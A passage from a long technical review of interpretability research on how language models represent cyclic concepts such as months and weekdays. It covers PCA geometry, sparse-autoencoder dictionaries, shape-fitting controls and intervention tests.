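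One theorem in the paper shows that a linear probe can recover a word's position in time from the waves, with a squared error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r when the probe uses the first r components. This works because a sum of enough sine waves can approximate a straight line. A test on the years from 1900 to 2020, with half of them held out, showed the predicted trend. So a probe that reads the year from a model's activations may be combining many waves, none of which represents the year alone, and its success does not show that the model has a separate "year" direction.

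### A circle without the months' own statistics

The months form a circle even without information about how often their names occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues edited the table so that every pair of months appeared together exactly as often as chance would predict, then recomputed the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The circle remained in calendar order, and the similarities between months came close to their original associations, which the researchers had deleted.

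The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", while the opposite is true of "beach" and "hurricane". In the researchers' model, each seasonal word is most common at one time of year and becomes rarer further from that time. The association between any two such words then depends only on the gap between their peak times. The associations among all the seasonal words form a large circulant table, whose leading eigenvalues grow with the number of words, so editing the 144 entries for the months barely changes them.

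A smaller experiment tested this explanation using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no associations between months. It recovered the circle. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order.

These results support a partial reduction to attributes, since December shares its time of year with words such as "ski". But that shared attribute is itself a position on a circle. "Winter" is one direction in the seasonal plane, no more basic than "late autumn". Karkada and colleagues also showed that if season and yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, affect co-occurrence independently, the seasonal waves and the other attributes occupy perpendicular dimensions. A word's vector is then a sum of parts, one of which is its position on the seasonal circle.

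The researchers only edited a table. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also remove some of the seasonal words around them. The researchers did not retrain a language model or try the same edit on weekdays. Other words may support the shape less for weekdays, since fewer words go with Tuesday than with December.

### A circle that disappears when there is room

The word-compressing network of Prieto and colleagues, whose directions for the months formed a circle, suggests another route from correlation to geometry. The network's estimate of whether a stretch of text contained word i is

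estimate = ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

Here f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, w is a word's direction, b is an adjustable constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The first term comes from the word itself, and the sum over all other words is the interference that superposition causes.

Interference can help a network when words are correlated, although researchers usually treat it as noise that the network has to suppress. The direction for "Christmas" lies near the one for "December", so the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually correct. On its own, "Christmas" produced an estimate of only 0.2, when the right answer was 1. The surrounding words improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the samples that contained "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel,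 so a list of months does not make the network wrongly detect "Christmas".

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is often used in training, also favors overlapping directions. Giving each of d words a strong direction of its own takes a total squared weight of about d, while projecting all of them onto m shared dimensions takes only m. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words were more common with weight decay or with few dimensions. They also obtained the month circle in a two-layer transformer and a weekday circle from a different collection of web text.

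There is some evidence of the same link in full language models. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that SAE features that tend to be active together lie near each other far more often than by chance.

The months remained distinguishable after compression. A linear decoder could recover which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, even though no two months had perpendicular directions. Two coordinates aren't enough to encode the presence or absence of twelve months, so the directions must extend well beyond the plane of the circle. The flat plot shows what neighbouring months have in common but omits most of what distinguishes them.

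The circle disappears when the network has more dimensions. The researchers showed this with artificial data in which twelve features had cyclic correlations. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to cancel the interference. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction and no cyclic order remained. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the months' directions also became perpendicular with more dimensions, but the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in order.

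The two statistical accounts disagree about whether the circle remains when the number of dimensions is unlimited. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues it does, because the word vectors then reproduce the table of associations exactly. The accounts differ because they assume different training objectives. The compressing network is trained only to identify words, and the words' directions overlap because it has too little space. A word embedding model is trained to make the overlap between words' directions match their association.

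A language model predicts the next token, which is not quite either task. If the circles were only a response to crowding, one might expect them to fade in larger models. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found circles of calendar dates in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. This is weak evidence against the crowding explanation, because a larger model probably also represents more features and may be just as crowded.

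### Correlated words and computed quantities

Some circles can't come from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "December", is present. Its position relative to other features reflects which of them occur together. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear probe can read, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. When several of these are plotted together, they form a map or a circle because the quantities have that structure.

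Two small networks showed value coding. One learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The other took two of the 1,000 largest US cities as input and learned which of eight compass directions led from the first to the second. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities occurred together more often than any others. The first network still developed circles, and the second developed a map. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the locations of the rest with an R² of 0.98.

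The researchers then tested whether the networks depended on these structures. They kept the value-coding directions and replaced everything else, more than 90 per cent of the dimensions, with its average. In a second test they removed the value-coding directions and kept the rest.

| What remains of the vectors | Accuracy, compass directions | Accuracy, addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
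| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Guessing would be right about one time in eight on the compass task if all compass directions were equally common, and less than one time in a hundred on the addition task. The value-coding directions therefore contained almost everything the networks needed. In these cases a circle or a map exists because the task requires the quantity.

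In practice, a linear probe can't separate the two kinds of feature. The theorem about years showed that word statistics alone can produce vectors from which a probe reads a number. The cosine and sine of a month are just as readable in the compressing network, where every feature codes presence. The researchers removed all correlations from the data for the two small tasks, but in ordinary text weekdays are correlated, and people also calculate with them. A language model's weekday circle could therefore come from both the correlations and the calculations. Prieto and colleagues suggest that one representation may combine the two kinds of feature, with a city's vector containing one part for its identity and another for its coordinates.

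A presence-coded circle is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, since twelve one-dimensional features are enough to represent it. But a value-coded cosine violates Olah's rule that a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

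### Arcs from any gradual change

The mathematics that explains the month circle also shows how easily PCA produces curves. Take five words in a row, "tiny", "small", "medium", "large" and "huge", with the same correlations as before: 0.5 between neighbours, 0.2 between words two apart and 0 otherwise. Nothing wraps around. PCA gives these coordinates:

| Word | First component | Second component |
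|---|---|---|
| tiny | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| small | 0.53 | −0.20 |
| medium | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| large | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| huge | −0.65 | 0.47 |

The points form a horseshoe, with "tiny" and "huge" at its two tips. In the plot, "tiny" is slightly closer to "huge" than to "large", although its correlation with both is zero. The second component is what remains of a gradual change after PCA has extracted the first. A reader might mistake it for a second feature in the model, "extreme in size", which "tiny" and "huge" share, but the calculation included no such feature.

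The arcs researchers have found for the years of the twentieth century could have the same explanation. Modell and colleagues attributed the arcs to their usefulness to later layers, but they would appear even if no later layer used them, as long as the similarity between years falls smoothly with the time between them. A closed loop is better evidence than an arc, since it closes only if the last items are similar to the first.

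Using a different plotting method may not show whether a shape comes from the analysis. Prieto and colleagues point out that PCA on a table of correlations is equivalent to classical multidimensional scaling on the corresponding distances. Finding a horseshoe with both methods is therefore no stronger evidence than finding it with one.

The similarities behind such a curve are real properties of the vectors, so calling it an artefact can be too strong. But it is a mistake to treat each bend or component as an additional feature of the model.

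### Polytopes from random categories

Other geometric findings hold for almost any data. Kiho Park and colleagues studied the vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next token. They reported that categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They also found that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal", as their theory of hierarchical concepts predicted.

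In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated objects. These also formed polytopes and showed the same right angles. Joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. A longer version with the same title adds that the results appear even when random numbers replace the model's trained output vectors.

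Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. The model, Gemma 2B, has 2,048, so the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02, and most angles are within one or two degrees of a right angle. Polytopes arise just as easily, since any four points not in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

The other part is a step called whitening, which Park and colleagues applied before measuring any angles. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, which pushes them towards being perpendicular. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* illustrates the effect with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are exactly perpendicular after whitening, and an invented category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c. If the vector for "blegg" is the average of those three, it is perpendicular to the step from "blegg" to a and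 to the step from a to b, so a meaningless category has all the right angles of a hierarchy.

Calendar order is much less likely to arise by chance. Seven random points in a plane lie in weekday order around their centre, clockwise or anticlockwise, about once in 360 tries. Twelve random points lie in month order about once in 20 million tries. The objection of Golechha and colleagues therefore does not apply to the month circle. It is a little stronger for weekdays, because a researcher who looks at several planes in each of 32 layers has many chances to find a one-in-360 coincidence, even though neighbouring layers are similar.

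### What the prompt adds

Most plots of calendar circles come from prompts that are identical except for the day or month. Tiblias and colleagues measured how similar the texts in such collections are, and found an average of 0.96 for the weekday and month prompts of Engels and colleagues, compared with averages between 0.80 and 0.85 for their own more varied prompts. With a fixed template, almost all the variation between activations comes from the word that changes, so the structure of the days or months dominates the plot even if it matters little in ordinary text.

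The template can also change the shape. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the names of the months alone, "May" was out of place at every layer, presumably because the word is also a verb. When each name followed "The month of the year is", "May" moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. Some patterns came from the way Gemma splits text into tokens. Each digit is a token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. The largest component for US states mainly separated one-token names from two-token names, such as "New York", so the researchers left it out of their comparison.

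Gupta and colleagues report that after a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", the model gives the seven weekday names a combined 74 per cent of the probability for the next token, compared with 2 per cent after a neutral sentence. They warn that such arithmetic questions may impose seven separate states on an activation that the model is about to turn into one of seven words.

The clearest case comes from Tiblias and colleagues, who gave models short stories in which three people did something on three different dates. When the question that followed was who did it first, the activations at the prompt's last token formed a circle of dates, but when it was who did it in spring, they formed separate clusters for the seasons. Dates therefore have no single shape in the model, because the activation at the end of the prompt contains whatever the question requires, which may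 be a position in the year or only a season.

### Testing a shape against its rivals

Fitting a circle to labelled data proves little unless the fit could have failed. A linear map from 4,096 dimensions to two can put the average activations of the seven weekdays in almost any arrangement, including calendar order, alphabetical order and the shape of a letter.

One control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the fit, which shows how good a result the method produces when the labels have no real order. Another is to leave out some values entirely, for example by fitting the plane without Thursday and then checking whether Thursday falls between Wednesday and Friday. Leaving out only some of the sentences about Thursday is a weaker check, because the fit has already used the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix passed both controls.

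Even a shape that passes may be only one of several that fit. Tiblias and colleagues built a method for comparing them, called supervised multi-dimensional scaling. The researcher first chooses a rule for the distance between two labels. For a circle of dates, with δ as the fraction of a year between them, the rule is

d = 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))

so that dates six months apart are at distance 2 and dates three months apart at about 1.41. Other rules describe a line, a semicircle or a set of equally distant clusters. The method constructs the ideal shape from these distances, fits a linear map from the activations to it, and applies the map to sentences it has not used. The error, called stress, is

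S = Σ (distance after mapping − d)² / Σ d²

A higher value of −log S means a better fit. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27, the semicircle 2.15, the line 1.85 and the clusters 0.46. In a separate run, shuffling the dates lowered the circle's score from 1.93 to 1.00. For twentieth-century events, the semicircle fitted best, as one would expect if association between years falls off smoothly. Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line best, but the researchers note that their labels were spaced logarithmically.

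The circle clearly beats the clusters and the shuffled labels, but its lead over the semicircle is small. With ordinary cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the second, third or fourth. The researchers separated them by resampling the same data 500 times. Resampling shows the ranking is stable for these sentences, but it adds no new sentences, so the very small error margins overstate the evidence. The researchers ran the shuffled-label control only for the winning shape. Some shapes may be easier to fit than others even with meaningless labels, so a fair comparison would subtract each shape's own shuffled-label baseline.

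The method can only test shapes that someone has proposed, and it can't distinguish between them when there are too few categories. When the question was only whether a date fell in a warm or a cold month, nearly all the shapes received the same score, because two clusters fit almost any of them.

Comparing models gives better evidence of where the circle comes from. Only the Llama models answered the questions better than chance, yet the circles of dates in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B fitted better than Llama's, with scores of 2.86 and 2.61. A model can evidently have a well-formed circle without being able to use it for the task, which is what we would expect if the circle comes from the statistics of text. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, adding noise to as few as two of the fitted dimensions lowered accuracy, while noise in random sets of fewer than 100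 dimensions had no detectable effect. A circle that comes from the statistics of text may therefore still carry information needed to answer the questions.

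## What does a sparse autoencoder find in a circular concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, so researchers do not have to propose a shape first, as they do when fitting one to labelled activations. However, the way researchers train SAEs favours separate elements for Monday, Tuesday and so on, even when the underlying object is a smooth circle. Finding one element per day therefore does not show that the model stores seven separate features.

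### Why the penalty favours many small pieces

In a simple case, a concept's points lie on a circle of radius 1, with every angle equally likely, and an SAE has directions spaced evenly around the circle. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it rebuilds each point from the directions on either side. The penalty is commonly the sum of the activations. It is 1 for a point exactly on one of the directions, and 1.41 for a point midway between two directions that are 90 degrees apart, because each has to contribute 0.71. The penalty can't be less than 1 for any point, since the contributions have to add up to a vector of length 1.

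Other SAEs limit how many elements can be active at once. If only one can be active, the SAE has to use the nearest direction, which leaves an error.

| Directions around the circle | Average sum of activations, with exact rebuilding | Average squared error, with one active element |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 7 | 1.07 | 6% |
| 12 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

Both penalties keep falling as the SAE adds directions, so training favors dividing the circle more and more finely. It favors division even more strongly when the days are seven isolated points, because seven directions then reconstruct every day exactly, with one active element and a penalty of 1. We should therefore expect local detectors whether the model has a smooth circle or seven separate states.

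Small experiments agree with this calculation. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle. An SAE with two elements had to use both on every input, and used its constant offset to shift the circle. With ten elements, the directions spread around the circle and only some were active for each point. Their positions were arbitrary, since rotating all of them together would have worked just as well. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that adding elements kept reducing the total loss slightly until the circle held dozens of them.

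Those extra elements may leave fewer for other features. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of elements among features. An SAE can keep adding elements to a common circle for small gains while a rare feature gets none. This can happen when the gains from dividing the circle shrink more slowly than the features' frequencies fall from common to rare ones. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with slowly shrinking gains, and all the others were simple yes-or-no features. An SAE with 100 million elements found only 3 million features.

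They leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, and one result suggests that real SAEs may not. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped dividing the manifold early, probably because an element becomes active when its reading passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, an element is active only within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 0.5, but up to 77 degrees away at radius 2. Radius also varies in GPT-2's weekday cluster, so results from a perfect ring may overstate how finely an SAE would divide that cluster.

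### Capture, tiling and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026) describes more generally what an SAE can do with a curved shape. It models an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few of many possible manifolds. At "Monday", the sum might include a point on the weekday circle and a point on a curve for how formal the text is. A manifold can span more dimensions than the number of values needed to specify a position on it, as a circle spans two dimensions although a single angle specifies a position on it.

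An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of elements can reconstruct every point on it, using no more elements than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For a circle, two elements would be enough, and they would act as coordinates. The alternative is tiling, in which each element responds to one region. In the purest form of tiling, called shattering, the regions barely overlap, and the active element changes from one region to the next. Dilution lies between capture and shattering. Several redundant elements are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve, so no small group can reconstruct the whole shape.

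The paper proves that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose that a manifold occupies k dimensions, that some k elements of the dictionary span exactly those dimensions, and that the SAE's reconstruction error is small. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then an idealised procedure for choosing the active elements captures the manifold with an error of similar size. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so all the directions must be at least 70 degrees apart. Seven day directions spaced evenly in a plane break this condition, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62.

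The theorem assumes that the right elements exist and gives no reason to expect that training will find them. An SAE's encoder also chooses elements more crudely than the idealised procedure. In the experiment with a single circle, the SAE could use a constant offset to shift the circle to where two non-negative elements could reach every point. The offset is an obstacle in a language model because it would apply to every token, including the great majority that have nothing to do with weekdays.

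To see what training does in practice, the researchers built artificial activations with 128 dimensions from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 elements, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they chose as many elements as the manifold has dimensions and measured how well those elements rebuilt its part of the activation.

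Capture was best when about four elements could be active. With fewer, the SAE used the same elements for unrelated manifolds, and with many more, redundant elements were active at every point. Even the best setting can't have captured everything, because the manifolds occupy between two and three dimensions on average, so capturing four at once would take about ten active elements. The benchmark is also probably less crowded than a language model. The 48 manifolds together need about 126 dimensions, so they would just fit into 128 without overlapping, but the researchers placed them at random and they did overlap.

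The researchers also tested a real model, training five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 elements and mostly 64 to 256 active at once. They tested the SAEs on nine properties, including weekdays, years, temperature, age and the colours that form a bowl in that layer. None of the SAEs achieved compact capture. As the researchers added elements, the rebuilt shape kept improving well past the number of dimensions it occupied and then levelled off, a pattern they classify as dilution.

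The elements for years show that an SAE can divide a concept in more than one way. Most of the SAEs had some elements that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The last-digit elements may respond mainly to a token such as "5" and so be weaker evidence of a reduction to attributes than they appear, because Llama-3.1-8B splits "1995" into the tokens "199" and "5", and the researchers took the activation at the last token.

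The researchers also compared different SAEs. Their dictionaries matched only weakly, but their activations on points from the same manifold were arranged in very similar ways. If each dictionary element corresponded to a separate feature of the model, different SAEs should find more of the same elements. The similar arrangements suggest that the shape is a property of the model, whereas many of the elements depend on how an SAE happened to divide that shape.

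Curved shapes also seem to limit how well SAEs reconstruct activations. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 published SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations helped to predict how quickly reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, and predicted this better than the layer's depth alone. In experiments with 150 artificial manifolds, the number of values needed to specify a position controlled how quickly the error fell, while curvature controlled how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The Gemma evidence is a correlation across layers, which may differ in other ways, but the artificial manifolds support a causal role for geometry.

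### Searching for circles in a dictionary

If an SAE scatters a circle over many elements, researchers have to gather them again. Engels and colleagues developed a procedure that led them to the weekday circle:

1. Group the dictionary elements whose directions have high cosine similarity.
2. Run the SAE on many activations and rebuild each one using only the elements of one group, leaving out activations for which none of them is active.
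3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look for a shape, either by eye or with the scores for irreducibility.

On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both almost exactly. In GPT-2, the researchers found the three calendar clusters discussed earlier among about 25,000 elements. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 elements to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a similarity below 0.5. They inspected around 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting groups, and only the weekdays and months stood out as clearly interesting and irreducible. In the plots of these two groups, "weekend" appeared between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

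Two groups in 2,000 is 0.1 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues list several possible reasons for finding so few: they may have failed to interpret some groups, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the grouping may be too weak, or there may really be few of them.

People inspecting plots by eye are more likely to notice shapes whose order they already know. Anyone can see that Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are in sequence, but a ring for an unfamiliar quantity would look like a cloud of unrelated words. Viewers are less likely to have imagined the calendar circles, because only one of the thousands of groups contained weekdays and could have formed a weekday circle by chance.

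The grouping step is also biased towards shapes that an SAE has tiled, and can miss those it has captured. On the idealised weekday circle, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.62, so a chain of links joins all seven days even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. Two perpendicular elements that captured the circle would have a similarity of zero, so the procedure would put them in different groups.

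*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* replaces similarity of direction with patterns of joint activity. It borrows the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when element i is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of elements and the second over single elements. The number hᵢ accounts for how often element i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two elements tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other elements. A captured manifold should have positive couplings throughout its group. Shattering should produce negative ones, because the element for Monday is silent when the one for Tuesday is active, and dilution should produce a mixture. The researchers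 group elements with strong couplings of either sign, then check whether a few principal components account for most of the group's activity.

In a test with nine elements, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the elements. When they applied the method to a whole SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a shape nobody had proposed, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

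Exclusion is hard to detect for rare features. If the elements for Monday and Tuesday are each active on one token in a thousand, they would coincide by chance only once in a million tokens. It therefore takes many millions of tokens to distinguish elements that exclude each other from unrelated elements that rarely coincide. The researchers regard the method as a workaround, because elements that respond to several things obscure the pattern.

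### One weekday feature or ten

The number of weekday elements also depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest SAE in a family for GPT-2 has 768 elements, and only one is a weekday element, which responds to all seven days. A larger SAE in the family, with tens of thousands of elements, has ten weekday elements, of which seven respond to one day each and three respond to every day.

The larger SAE thus represents Tuesday as a part shared by all seven days plus a part of its own. This is a modest reduction to attributes, since the shared part corresponds to "day of the week". But none of the ten elements covers just Saturday and Sunday, as a "weekend" element would. The shared part also can't explain the order of the days, because it is the same for all of them.

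The small SAE has one weekday element and the large SAE has ten. It makes more sense to treat the two dictionaries as descriptions of the same GPT-2 activations at different levels of detail than as lists of the model's own features.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of description is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

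A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. In a crosscoder dictionary of 10 million elements, ten tracked the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Two elements were active at a time for most counts, and the elements for higher counts covered wider ranges.

They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting, helix-like curve, and six principal components accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. Activations rebuilt from the ten elements followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the elements' directions. A linear probe could also predict the count from a single direction, with an R² of 0.985, but like the probe for years, it did not reveal that the counts lie on a curve.

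Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a single line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or need very long vectors at the far end. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through about six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish.

Two experiments showed that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing the subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. The researchers also took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. These results fit a curve and ten elements equally well, because both describe the same subspace.

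The descriptions differ more at the next step, where an attention head compares the current count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. In geometric terms, the head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It then responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. In terms of elements, the explanation is a list of which count elements interact with which width elements, such as "35 to 50 characters so far" with "previous line 40 to 60 characters long". With ten elements on each side, the list could have 100 entries, all of which follow from the same rotation.

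Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions as valid, but say that the fragmented one imposes a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. This is like preferring the equation of a circle to a long list of points on it. The preference is reasonable when the equation also predicts what the next layer does.

The elements were still more useful for discovery. The researchers had first tried probes and interventions without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They also note that the geometric approach takes a lot of work and is easiest when the researcher already knows which number varies along the curve. A concept like "irony" may have no such number.

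The ten count elements are easy to see as pieces of a curve because their borders are unnatural. Nobody would suppose that "35 to 55 characters" is a basic concept of the model. The weekday elements look more like a list of real units because their borders coincide with names people already use, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", but an SAE could have produced both sets in the same way.

### Blocks instead of single directions

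One response is to change the dictionary so that it no longer has to break up a plane. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun divide the dictionary into blocks of several directions and remove the rule that activations can't be negative. Training limits the number of active blocks, but every direction in an active block can contribute. One block with two directions can then represent any point on a circle, so dividing the circle further brings no benefit.

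On artificial sums of manifolds, the blocks recovered the shapes much better than an SAE did, even when the SAE could use its best-matching directions. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curved edges at particular angles, the neurons and the SAE elements each covered a range of angles, while one block covered all of them smoothly. The block also contained a faster wave that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some families of neurons responded equally to a curve and the same curve turned around.

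Fel and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each block used in DINOv3, a modern vision model. Averaging over 32,000 concepts, they found that most blocks used two to four of the 16 dimensions available. That is a far larger share than two interesting groups in 2,000. However, images vary continuously in angle, position and size, and they make the claim only for vision models.

A method that uses blocks has its own bias, because it can group separate features into one block. Suppose a language model had seven perpendicular day features, only one of which is ever active at a time. A block with seven directions could hold all of them while counting as only one active block, just as it could hold a circle. Two independent features that often occur together could share a block for the same reason. Whether a method finds the weekdays in one block or in seven elements therefore does not prove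 whether they are a single irreducible feature or separate ones. Fel and colleagues describe any such method as a hypothesis about how representations are structured.

### Random directions that score well

An SAE can also perform well on standard tests without having found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts kept at or near random values. The dictionary directions stayed at random values in one version and could move only about 37 degrees from their random starting points in another. The remaining parts learned as usual from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

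| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well automatic labels fit the elements | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few elements | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of elements, some will respond to recognisable things even if their directions are mostly random. A convincing label such as "Tuesday" is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the labelled element's direction.

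Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. They placed 3,200 one-dimensional features in 100 dimensions and made some features far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, although they reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. SAEs can therefore miss the true features even when none of them are curved, so a messy set of SAE elements is not in itself evidence for a manifold.

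These results cast less doubt on the calendar circles than on the labels of single elements, because random directions would not be expected to follow the order of the week. A useful control would be to repeat the search by Engels and colleagues on an SAE with fixed random directions. If the circle did not appear in that dictionary, its order in the original one must have come from training on the model's activations.

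### What seven day features leave open

An SAE could plausibly learn one element per day from at least three different kinds of model. One kind has seven separate states, which seven elements describe perfectly. Another has a continuous circle, but the training text mostly mentions the seven named days, so the SAE mainly needs directions at those seven points.

The third is the imaginary model from the beginning, in which every day has three of seven overlapping attributes, such as "within one day of Tuesday". Describing a day by its attributes takes three elements with activations of 1 each, for a total sparsity penalty of 3. A single element pointing in the day's direction has a penalty of only 1.73. The SAE would therefore learn elements for the days instead of the attributes, even if later layers use each attribute separately.

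Seven day elements show that the activations for different days are distinct enough to tell apart with a simple threshold on one reading. They also let researchers conveniently add or remove a particular day during a run. But they are compatible with all three kinds of reduction, and with the view that the circle is a single unit.

Phrases about times between the named days could help distinguish some of these possibilities. If the elements tile a circle, a phrase such as "in the small hours between Monday and Tuesday" should partially activate both neighbouring elements, just as a line of 50 characters partially activates two neighbouring elements in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The phrase should usually activate only one of the two if the days are seven separate states. An SAE trained on few such phrases might not show this difference clearly, so researchers would also have to check the model's original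 activations.

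## Does the model calculate with the circle?

GPT-2 arranges the months in a circle but can't count along it. Engels and colleagues tested it on 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is" and 49 similar ones about weekdays. It got 10 of the month questions right, where random guessing among the valid names would get about 12, and 8 of the weekday questions, where guessing would get about 7.

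A model that answers such questions might still not use its circle. An intervention has to pass two tests to show that the circle carries the information. First, changing only the position on the circle should change the answer to match the new position. Second, replacing the rest of the activation with uninformative values should leave the answer unchanged. Researchers can strengthen the case by showing that removing the shape worsens the model's performance, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the curve that represents character counts.

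Passing these tests doesn't show how the model uses the information. A later layer could rotate October's position by four steps to reach February. Or it could use the position only to identify the month as October, and then do the sum another way.

### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the same questions. Each question combined a starting day or month with a number of steps, from one to a full cycle. They counted an answer as correct if the right name scored highest among the valid names.

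| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

The two larger models did well on months but failed almost completely when the researchers wrote such sums in mathematical notation, for example "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

To find the circle, the researchers took the activations at the starting day's token and kept only the first five principal components, to avoid overfitting. Within these, they fitted the readings for the cosine and sine of the day's angle. To turn Monday into Friday, they replaced the activation with

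new activation = average activation + D(Friday's point − average point)

Here D converts a pair of readings back into a vector in activation space, and the averages run over all the prompts. The only thing specific to the day in the new activation is its position on the circle. For Friday, this is the ideal point calculated from its angle, not one taken from prompts about Friday. The researchers tried every question with every other starting day or month, which gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

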